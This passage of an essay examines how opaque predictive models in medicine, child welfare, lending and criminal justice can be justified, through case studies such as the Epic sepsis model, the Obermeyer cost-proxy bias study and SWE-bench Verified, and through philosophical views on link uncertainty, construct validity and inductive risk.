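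Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise and not what matters to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input can improve a model's score on old records without providing an earlier warning.

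Results elsewhere varied widely. The meta-analysis, which pooled studies covering 922,754 cases, found an overall value of 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. No one could have known how well the model would work at a particular hospital without testing it there.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, with a different training population and target. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version on their own records, and its target is a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.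 The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model, and the new version did better at every site.

It still raised many false alarms. At Michigan, 4.1% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis. With the alarm set to catch 60% of these, the model correctly cleared 83% of the others. Of every 1,000 visits, about 41 involved sepsis and 959 did not, so:

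correct alarms = 41 × 0.60 ≈ 25

false alarms = 959 × 0.17 ≈ 163

share of alarms that were correct = 25 / (25 + 163) ≈ 13%

The best site reached 26%. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's cut-off might get very different results. These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was ready, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own tests. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's first version.

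London's supporters can claim this case as evidence. Outside testing exposed the problem and later tests confirmed an improvement, all without anyone explaining an individual prediction. The first version was a form of logistic regression, the kind of model that the pneumonia researchers had preferred to a neural network. Its replacement combines many decision trees and is harder to interpret. The replacement also had better labels and local training, so the added complexity may not explain the improvement. But hospitals had been relying on the first version for up to three years before the Michigan study appeared. A record of success protects patients only if someone has checked it in the relevant setting before patients depend on the model.

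### Whether accurate predictions improve outcomes

Drug trials can count how many patients recover, but the sepsis studies mostly counted correct predictions, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the new model reduced deaths. An alert benefits a patient only if it reaches someone in time, that person takes it seriously, and the treatment that follows helps. When the new model caught a case, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. That leaves time to act, but it doesn't show that anyone acted or that patients were better off.

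Buijsman reviews experiments in which accurate advice did not help. In one from 2023, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than recruiters with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. Neither experiment was about medicine, but both show that a model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of its users' accuracy.

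Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the whole procedure. Swedish breast-cancer screening normally uses two radiologists. In a study published in 2023, which Buijsman also describes, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. This took much less work than using two radiologists and detected a larger share of cancers. That share, the procedure's sensitivity, is much closer to what patients care about than the AI system's accuracy alone, though earlier detection doesn't always save a life.

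Reliabilists can accommodate such evidence. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating how well people and AI perform together as one indicator of reliability. The system in the hotel experiment would score badly on that indicator, because people did no better with it than without it.

### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning regard computational reliabilism as essential, but think it concentrates on how engineers design and test a system in the laboratory. They cite a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the eye. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit and centred images. In clinics, many photographs were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system did much worse on them or could not process them at all. It became a burden on the nurses who had to use it.

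They argue that medical staff need an institutional explanation, an account from the organisations behind a system of why staff should rely on it in their work. It covers the designers' aims, whose data they used, how clinicians took part, where the system has been tested and when it will be tested again. For the pneumonia network, doctors would have learned from it that the predictions assumed each patient would get the usual care for someone with that medical history. A list of the most important inputs would only have shown them that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

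Such an account goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used another Epic model to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was arguably no riskier than the alternatives at the time. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and doctors' knowledge of the disease had all changed, and Theunissen and Browning think hospitals should by then have stopped relying on the model without independent testing. They therefore want each institutional explanation to include a plan for regular audits.

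Patients may need the same information. One author's friend had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy when doctors pressed her to have another round, because a model predicted that it would make the cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how developers had trained the model, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was also weighing how miserable the treatment would be, and an accuracy figure could not settle that for her.

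Theunissen and Browning concede that a system can be trustworthy without post hoc explanations of its decisions. They disagree with London mainly about how much people need to know besides an accuracy score. Their proposal also depends on the honesty and competence of the organisation that writes the explanation. Epic vouched for its first sepsis model with its own published figures, and hospitals needed outsiders to check them, which is the purpose of third-party assurance.

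### Explanations and the correction of mistakes

Buijsman challenges London's side by its own standard, which is what produces the best outcomes over time. Every system makes mistakes, so its long-run results depend partly on whether people can find and correct them. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess that shape and colour were to blame. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose, and an explanation might help developers repair them more precisely. It might also help someone who accepts the facts behind a decision but thinks the reasoning was bad, since that person has to know what it was.

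The evidence for this is still thin. Buijsman reports that people's decisions improve little or not at all when researchers show them the importance of each input or a counterfactual explanation. Buijsman thinks these methods fail to make people understand the model, so the studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. A few experiments with explanations designed for a particular task had better results. Buijsman also admits that hoping for precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a neural network other than retraining it. Epic's model improved after changes to its target and training data, and critics could identify the problems with both by knowing what went into the model, without tracing how it reached any particular score.

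Buijsman also makes the larger concession that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to replace it with a less accurate process that people can explain. Buijsman would still object on other grounds, such as people's ability to challenge decisions about their own lives, but thinks careful design can often meet these objections. People need to be able to explain the final decision, and they can sometimes do that without explaining the model.

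One of Buijsman's examples is a health insurer that uses AI to screen claims. If a claim scores high enough, the company pays it automatically. An employee assesses every other claim without help from the AI and approves many of them. Anyone whose claim fails can therefore ask a person why. For the automatic payments, the company relies on the system's record, which it checks regularly.

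## The view that the link between model and world decides

An insurer that pays claims automatically can check its record, because an employee can read a paid claim and decide whether the policy covered it. A court can't check predictions of crime this way because it mostly sees arrests, so a model with a long record of success may have been predicting arrests rather than crime. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan treats the connection between a model and the world as the main issue. She argues that people learn about something from a model only as far as evidence connects the two, and that they can often learn from it without knowing how it works inside.

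### Schelling's segregation model

Philosophers of science have often held that simple models give more understanding than complicated ones. Sullivan's first example is a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to understand why so many populations are segregated by race. He used two types of coin on a checkerboard to stand for people of two races, with empty squares as vacant houses. His one rule was that a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if five of them differ from it (62.5%) and moves if six do (75%). Once no coin has to move, the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are different.

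Anyone can understand this model completely, but Sullivan points out that they may still not understand segregation. The rule fully explains how the simulation works. Schelling wanted to know whether segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions, and the model shows that it could. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. The model alone doesn't explain why real cities are segregated, and when Schelling introduced it, nobody had evidence that such preferences led real people to move. W. A. V. Clark's tests in the early 1990s provided some evidence, which Sullivan calls limited. If researchers had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the model would have been just as easy to understand but would not have explained any real segregation.

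Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and the thing people use it to understand. Reducing it requires evidence from outside the model. Depending on the subject, people might run a clinical trial, follow a population for years or check whether other models show the same pattern.

Sullivan thinks the details of how a model runs matter much less than the link between the model and the world. A program can compute a factorial such as 7! in more than one way, and a climate scientist who needs the answer doesn't need to know which one it used. Schelling's result is the same on a computer as on a board, and nobody has to track individual coins to learn from it. But she thinks someone who knew only that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out would learn nothing about segregation, because they wouldn't know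 that the dots move according to preferences.

### Three networks that are equally hard to see into

Sullivan then compares three neural networks. They are about equally opaque, but she thinks people can learn very different amounts from them.

One network distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to do a biopsy, so much medical evidence connects the network's input with the disease. The link is good for white skin, which made up most of the training images, but poor for other skin.

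Another, called Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 medical conditions from the hospital records of more than 700,000 patients. It did especially well on conditions that doctors find hard to predict, such as schizophrenia, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that the number of tests does little to predict who will get it. To Sullivan, this suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. She regards the patterns it found as hypotheses for medical researchers to investigate.

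The link between model and world is weakest for a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained on photographs from dating websites. Shown five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person, it identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. They offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and face shape. But they acknowledged that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory. The network's accuracy therefore does very little to support it.

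This comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because all three networks were opaque. To show that opacity doesn't matter, Sullivan would need to compare pairs of models with equally good links, one readable and one not, and find that people learned as much from both.

### Whether the model can stay closed

Some philosophers accept Sullivan's view of the link between model and world but deny that people can ignore how the network works inside. They think the comparison with factorials fails. A factorial has a short definition, so people know what a program should compute without reading its code. Nobody has such a definition for a trained image classifier, and its developers didn't write its rules the way Schelling wrote the rules of his model. The classifier may be right for reasons unrelated to the causes of what it predicts. These critics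 agree that such a network can reveal correlations and suggest ideas to test, but they argue that to explain why something happens, people must also know how and why the model reproduces it.

They also doubt that the two kinds of ignorance are separate. Someone who discovers which features a network relies on learns about the model, and may also learn whether its link to the world is sound.

In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a later reply to the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, Sullivan agrees that people sometimes need to know which features matter to a model before they can judge its link to the world. How much they need to know depends on what they want to understand. She still expects most of the work of judging the link to happen outside the model. Her example is the pneumonia network, whose asthma pattern was real but no guide to planning treatment.

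In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan concedes that the more harm a mistaken conclusion could do, the more outside evidence people need and the more they need to see of the model's own inferences. She returns to the dating-site network, where saliency maps showed that the model relied heavily on make-up and hair style. In that case, an explanation supplied part of the evidence that the link between model and world was weak. The two sides are not far apart here, since both allow that looking inside a model can help people assess the link. Sullivan's remaining claim is that the link is what they should be assessing.

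Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misnamed the obstacle. A machine learning model is grounded in data from the start, so Jensen thinks the obstacle is ignorance of the causes behind the patterns it finds, or "mechanism uncertainty". This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants an explanation, but often a smaller one for someone who has to make a decision. A bank can lend sensibly without knowing why low balances are associated with missed payments, as long as the pattern continues and missed payments are the right thing to worry about. But causes matter when the decision changes the outcome, as it did for the asthmatic patients.

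### Construct validity

Sullivan writes about scientific understanding and sets aside the question of when to use a model. A hospital that only wants to choose patients for a programme may not care whether it understands their illnesses better. But it still depends on a link between the quantity in its records and what it wants to know about the patients. Construct validity concerns this link. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea into the study of fair algorithms and argued that how developers turn a construct into a measurable quantity affects how fair the resulting model is.

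Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, apply this view to the decision whether to build or use a model at all. They say a justified model needs at least three things: validity, agreement with the values of the people it affects, and reliability as conditions change. They put validity first because the others are hard to assess without it. If a court wants to predict crime but its tool predicts arrests, equally low error rates for Black and white defendants show only that the tool is even-handed in predicting arrests.

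Social scientists have several ways to test whether a measure captures its construct. The weakest is face validity, or whether the measure looks reasonable. Failing this test is a serious problem, but passing it is little evidence that the measure is valid. For convergent validity, researchers check whether the measure agrees with another measure of the same thing, though both may share a flaw. For discriminant validity, they check that it does not simply track something else. For years, psychologists' attempts to measure social intelligence failed this test because the scores rose and fell with scores for mental alertness. For predictive validity, researchers check whether the measure forecasts a related later event.

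Coston and colleagues give an example of the last test from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Researchers found that children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for an injury later, and concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. This evidence is useful because hospitals record injuries separately from the child welfare agency. It is less informative about neglect, which may never bring a child to a hospital.

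### Inputs, targets and populations that do not match

Coston and colleagues group the common threats to validity by what is misaligned with the decision. An input is misaligned if nobody can plausibly explain why it would be connected with the outcome, as when developers use photographs of faces to predict criminality. The connection can be indirect. Race was a recognised risk factor for dying of COVID-19, plausibly because it affects people's access to health care, so a model that predicts this risk is not invalid just because it uses race.

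Targets cause problems when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one people care about, as arrests differ from crimes. They can also be too narrow. A child welfare worker wants to prevent both immediate danger and long-term neglect, and a model that predicts only one of these may look better in testing than it is in use.

A subtler problem arises because records show only what happened after the decision that somebody actually made. Suppose a child welfare hotline has received 1,000 very similar reports. Staff investigated 900 of the families and offered them help, and 10% of the children later came to harm. Staff did not investigate the other 100, and 40% of those children came to harm. The numbers are invented, and assume that the two groups were otherwise alike. A model trained on all the records learns this risk:

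(900 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 0.13

The next such report gets a score of 13%, which looks low, so the hotline takes no action. But the risk without action is 40%. The score reflects outcomes for families who usually got help, and the hotline relied on it when deciding not to help. Pneumonia patients with asthma presented the same problem.

Developers can correct for this if their records include everything that influenced both the staff's decision and the outcome. They can then estimate what would happen to each family without an investigation. If the staff also relied on something unrecorded, such as a caller's tone of voice, developers may be able to calculate only a range for the risk. Explaining the original model would not help them choose a figure within that range.

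The people a model is tested on can differ from the people it is used on, even when the inputs and target are right. A lender knows whether people repaid only if it gave them loans, so a model tested on past borrowers has not been tested on the applicants it will be used to reject. In one study that Coston and colleagues cite, gaps between groups in a lending model's predictions were smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Another study used records of people New York police had stopped. A model could have equal error rates across groups among those people but very unequal ones among the city's residents.

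If developers know how the new population differs, they can sometimes adjust the test result. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 5% of salaried borrowers and 20% of self-employed ones. At home, 80% of borrowers are salaried, while in a new country only half are:

error at home = 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 8%

expected error abroad = 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 12.5%

The second figure is right only if salaried people in the new country resemble salaried people at home, and likewise for the self-employed. The lender needs evidence about the new country to know that. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since developers always train models on past data and use them to predict the future. People have to judge whether the mismatch is small enough.

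### The question for an oracle

Coston and colleagues propose a five-part protocol of questions to help people make that judgement. They illustrate it with invented answers for a child welfare hotline, where a worker decides which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

In the first part, people describe the decision. The hotline worker has the caller's allegations and some administrative records, and should send a report for investigation if the child may be in danger now or at risk later. Someone has already chosen to call, and if there is an investigation, someone else will decide whether to offer services to the family.

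The second part concerns construct validity and includes the protocol's most useful question. People write down what they would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. For the hotline, they might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They look at the outcomes they actually have only after this step, and then write down how each one differs from the oracle's answer.

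The hotline has two main outcomes to choose from. One is whether somebody reports the child again, perhaps within six months. The agency can see this for every child, but a family can be reported again when nothing is wrong, and a child can suffer without anyone calling. Poor families and families of colour are also more likely to be reported again than other families at the same level of risk. The other outcome is whether the agency removes the child from home within, say, two years. Removal may look closer to serious harm, but the agency observes it only for families it has investigated. The worker's decision can also affect either outcome, because an investigation may lead to help.

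In the third part, people give evidence that the inputs bear on the oracle's answer. An earlier finding of neglect might raise the risk, and regular care from a grandmother might lower it. The fourth part compares the population in the records with the one the model will meet. The hotline has reports from 2015 to 2020 and wants to use the model for at least the next five years. But in mid-2019 the law began to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so the later calls include some that nobody would have made before.

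The last part is to judge what the model would add and whether that outweighs the faults people have found. Hotline workers rarely have time to read all the administrative records, and a model might pick out risks that the caller didn't mention.

People can answer almost all of these questions before anyone has trained a model, so they don't need an explanation of how the model works. They need to know how families come to be reported, what caseworkers do and when the law changed. But the protocol is only a sketch, and it sets no limit on how far an available outcome may differ from the oracle's answer. Coston and colleagues had not tried it on a real project, and they say completing it would not be enough to justify a model. Reviewers who agreed on every fact about the hotline could still disagree about whether to go ahead. Who should have the final say over the target is a separate question.

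### A clear formula that ranks patients backwards

A small invented example shows how a model can be transparent and accurate and still fail on construct validity. A hospital has places in a programme that gives extra care to patients with the greatest health needs. It has no direct record of need, so it predicts each patient's cost over the coming year, in dollars:

cost = 2,000 + 1,500 × last year's visits

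Patients with a predicted cost of 8,000 or more get a place. In this hypothetical case, the formula predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the number of chronic conditions is a fair measure of need.

| | Chronic conditions | Visits last year | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Extra care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | No |
| Patient B | 2 | 6 | 11,000 | 11,000 | Yes |

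Patient A is sicker but gets nothing, perhaps because A lives far from the clinic or can't take time off work. The formula is fully visible, and testing it on new patients would reveal no errors, because the test would compare predicted costs with actual costs.

A counterfactual explanation would also be correct. Patient A would learn from it that four visits last year would have been enough for a place, since 2,000 + 1,500 × 4 = 8,000. A would then know how to get a higher score, but not that the hospital has measured the wrong thing. A doctor who reads the formula might notice the problem, because visits are its only input and the doctor knows that some sick people seldom visit. The hospital could confirm it only by checking how ill the patients are.

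### The algorithm that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial algorithm with this flaw. American health systems used it to help choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses, extra appointments and better coordination of care. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

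The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 at a large academic hospital they worked with. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

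At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Around the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

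The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, and it did this about equally well for both groups. One way to check for bias is to compare the average outcome of Black and white patients who have the same score:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score had similar average costs but very different levels of illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Both results are possible because Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to difficulties in reaching care, such as transport and work, and to discrimination and a lack of trust. When less money goes to Black patients who are equally ill, a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate their illness.

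There were reasons to choose costs. Sicker people cost more on average, insurers have good records of costs, and one aim of these programmes is to save money. An industry review of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted costs.

To see how much the prediction target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-condition model. The chronic-condition model was worse at identifying costly patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the total-cost model.

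The rise to 26.7% is better evidence of what a new target can achieve than the 46.5% from the simulation, in which the researchers swapped patients using health data directly. The new target is still a proxy. Doctors can record a condition only in patients they see, so the count may miss illness in people who have trouble getting care. The hospital also wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Like other health systems, it assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and somebody would have to test that link too.

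Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had instead picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

### Whether an explanation would have revealed the flaw

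Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records and costs, so they could find the flaw by comparing the scores with patients' health. They also knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. They note that outsiders who study commercial algorithms can often show that a disparity exists but can only guess at the reason. People who call for openness are therefore right that secrecy is an obstacle. In this case, though, the most revealing fact was the prediction target, which a developer could disclose in one sentence without explaining how the model calculates its scores.

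A good account of the model's inputs might still have made someone suspicious. The inputs included detailed past costs, and a reader who saw how much these mattered could have wondered whether the score measured illness or spending. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a similar case, in which the significant predictors in a stroke model included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These are not relevant to strokes, but people who use a lot of health care are more likely to have them on record, so the list of predictors showed that the model was partly measuring the use of care.

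Knowing a model's inputs can even suggest a partial repair. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients.

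Developers usually expect extra information to help, and it does help to predict the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show when it makes predictions of the real outcome worse. Let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the extra input and X the other inputs. In the simplest case, where the prediction depends on Z in a straight line, developers should leave Z out if, on average,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

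This means that among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with more of the proxy but less of the real outcome, or the reverse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same number of arrests there. But they are also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrests and worsens its predictions of crime.

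Developers can use their own data to calculate how Z relates to the proxy. To work out how Z relates to the real outcome, they need either a better measure of that outcome or an argument about how the records came about. A list of important inputs provides neither. An input can rank highly because it reflects need, spending, or both.

So an explanation could have led a careful reader to ask the right question about the hospital algorithm, but it would not have answered it. Many readers would have seen nothing odd in a model that gives weight to past costs, because sick people do tend to cost more. No ranking of the inputs would have included race, and somebody had to look at patients' health to find that Black patients at the 97th percentile had one more chronic condition on average.

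### Benchmarks for models without a single target

The hospital could have changed its algorithm's target from costs to chronic conditions. A general-purpose language model has no comparable target. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, then adjust it with further training, and people use it for contracts, medical questions and software. A company that wants to know whether the model suits one of these jobs usually starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers.

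A benchmark score is also a proxy for an ability, such as programming or reasoning. Coston and colleagues apply the same standard to tests as to models, so an assessment is valid if it evaluates what people want to assess. The methods from psychology also apply to benchmarks. If scores on a reasoning benchmark rise and fall with scores on a test of memorised facts, its designers have the same problem that researchers of social intelligence once had.

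SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can lose its link to the ability it is meant to measure. It consists of real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and automated tests determine whether the change counts as a solution. For a time, AI companies regularly quoted their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as the research organisation Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

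These faults push scores in opposite directions. A model may get credit for remembering the answer to a problem it has already seen, or get none for solving a problem in an unexpected way. The errors may not cancel out, because they can affect some models more than others. Research on a model's internals might help to show that it was recalling an answer, but someone has to examine the test itself to discover that it rejects good code.

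Even with a benchmark free of these faults, a company would still have more to find out. Suppose it wants a model to maintain its payroll software. It might ask the oracle whether the software will still pay people correctly a year after the model changes it, and whether its own engineers will be able to build on those changes. A score for solving isolated problems in public code is some evidence, but the company would get better evidence from a trial on its own software, in which engineers reviewed the changes and recorded what later broke.

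## The view that choosing the question is a public decision

Everyone agrees that staff should get the right pay, so a company that tries out a model on its payroll software knows what it wants. People disagree much more about what a lender, a court or a child welfare agency should aim for. On the fourth view, evidence about a model and its target can't settle these disagreements. Someone has to choose the question, decide which mistakes are tolerable and compare the model with other ways of doing the job. When the results affect the public, whoever makes those choices owes the public reasons for them.

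### Why the rules are what they are

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous and complex for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but can't see why it would hold. For instance, one study found that employees who installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. This rule is easy to follow, but the reason for it is unclear. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser is a sign of an informed consumer, but anyone could invent an explanation like that after seeing the result.

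Selbst and Barocas think people usually rely on intuition to judge a model from an explanation of how it works. This worked for the pneumonia model because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, doctors would have had no ready explanation and could not have told an error from a discovery. Machine learning is useful largely because it finds patterns that nobody expected, and intuition is least helpful for judging those patterns.

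Selbst and Barocas therefore want people to ask why a model has the rules it does, and to look for the answer in the choices its developers made. A lender may want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim can lead to a different target or different data. The lender then decides how to use the score. One lender might reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a local credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in poorly served neighbourhoods who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk warrants, and anyone can see that this is wrong without knowing how the model works.

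Chicago's police had a model that listed the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a year. The city sought funding by promising these people extra social services, but it only put them under surveillance. The predictions could have been equally accurate for either purpose, so testing the model would not have shown which purpose was right.

This is a strong argument that evidence about a model isn't enough, but evidence can still rule a model out. Nobody should use a list that predicts violence badly, whether for services or surveillance. Selbst and Barocas also think explanations are necessary, because people can't judge a rule they can't see.

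### How bad each mistake would be

Evidence is never complete, so people who accept a conclusion risk being wrong. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

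When a model produces a probability, this judgement goes into the cut-off. Suppose a child welfare hotline gets an accurate estimate, p, of the chance that a child is in danger, and an investigation would prevent the harm. Let M be the harm of missing a child in danger and N the harm of investigating a family for nothing. Investigating does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / (N + M)

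An agency that considers a missed child nine times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate when the predicted risk is above 10%, while one that considers it four times as bad should investigate above 20%. If a report scores 15%, the first agency will investigate the family and the second won't, even though they agree on every fact about the model.

Sullivan finds similar judgements in the data. In a large study of racial bias in American police stops, the records listed each driver's race as perceived by the officer. The researchers suggested that asking drivers, or having someone else judge from the licence photograph, might reduce errors. But what counts as an error depends on what people mean by race, which is a social and political question as well as a scientific one. A mistaken finding of no bias would leave a harmful practice in place. Sullivan sets a high standard of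 evidence for the dating-site network for a similar reason, since people have used claims about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics.

The argument from inductive risk applies at least as well to the decision to use a model, where a mistake harms someone directly. But the argument doesn't show that the public should make the judgement. Doctors and regulators routinely weigh missed illnesses against needless treatment, and few people think every such decision needs a public vote.

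### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics think that for one large class of models, the people in charge have mostly avoided these choices. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines this class as systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is an example. The definition excludes software that applies existing rules for welfare benefits, because people have already debated and chosen those rules, whereas in predictive optimization the rule is whatever best predicts the outcome.

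Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to applicants whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are refused licences more often, and some families move house to improve their scores. Parents can't plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Most people would reject this scheme, and Wang and colleagues think people accept similar ones in courts and hiring only because they are used to them.

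To test this, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight important ones for seven flaws. Two of the flaws are mismatches between target and construct and between the training data and the people a model is used on. The others are:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. One student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, another because he is failing, and only one of them needs a tutor. The decision can also change the outcome, since setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, as Wang and colleagues note.
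- Events in people's lives are hard to predict. People with little or no expertise in criminal justice were as accurate as COMPAS.
- Error rates can differ between groups in ways that no redesign will fix.
- A proper system for challenging decisions takes up the staff time that automation was supposed to save.
- People respond to the rules. One proposal would have given kidneys to the patients who stood to live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance, so the scheme gave people a reason to neglect their kidneys. Concern about this was one reason the proposal failed.

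The flaw in error rates is a matter of arithmetic. Take two groups of 1,000 defendants, with invented numbers. In group A, 500 will be arrested again, and in group B, 200 will. A tool finds 60% of these people in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are arrested again. It therefore flags 500 people in A and 200 in B, which gives:

wrongly flagged in A = 200 of the 500 who will not be arrested = 40%

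wrongly flagged in B = 80 of the 800 who will not be arrested = 10%

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but among people who would stay out of trouble, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The court could even out these rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but a flag would then mean something different in each. Unless the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal arrest rates, the court can't have both kinds of equality, and collecting more data won't settle which it should prefer.

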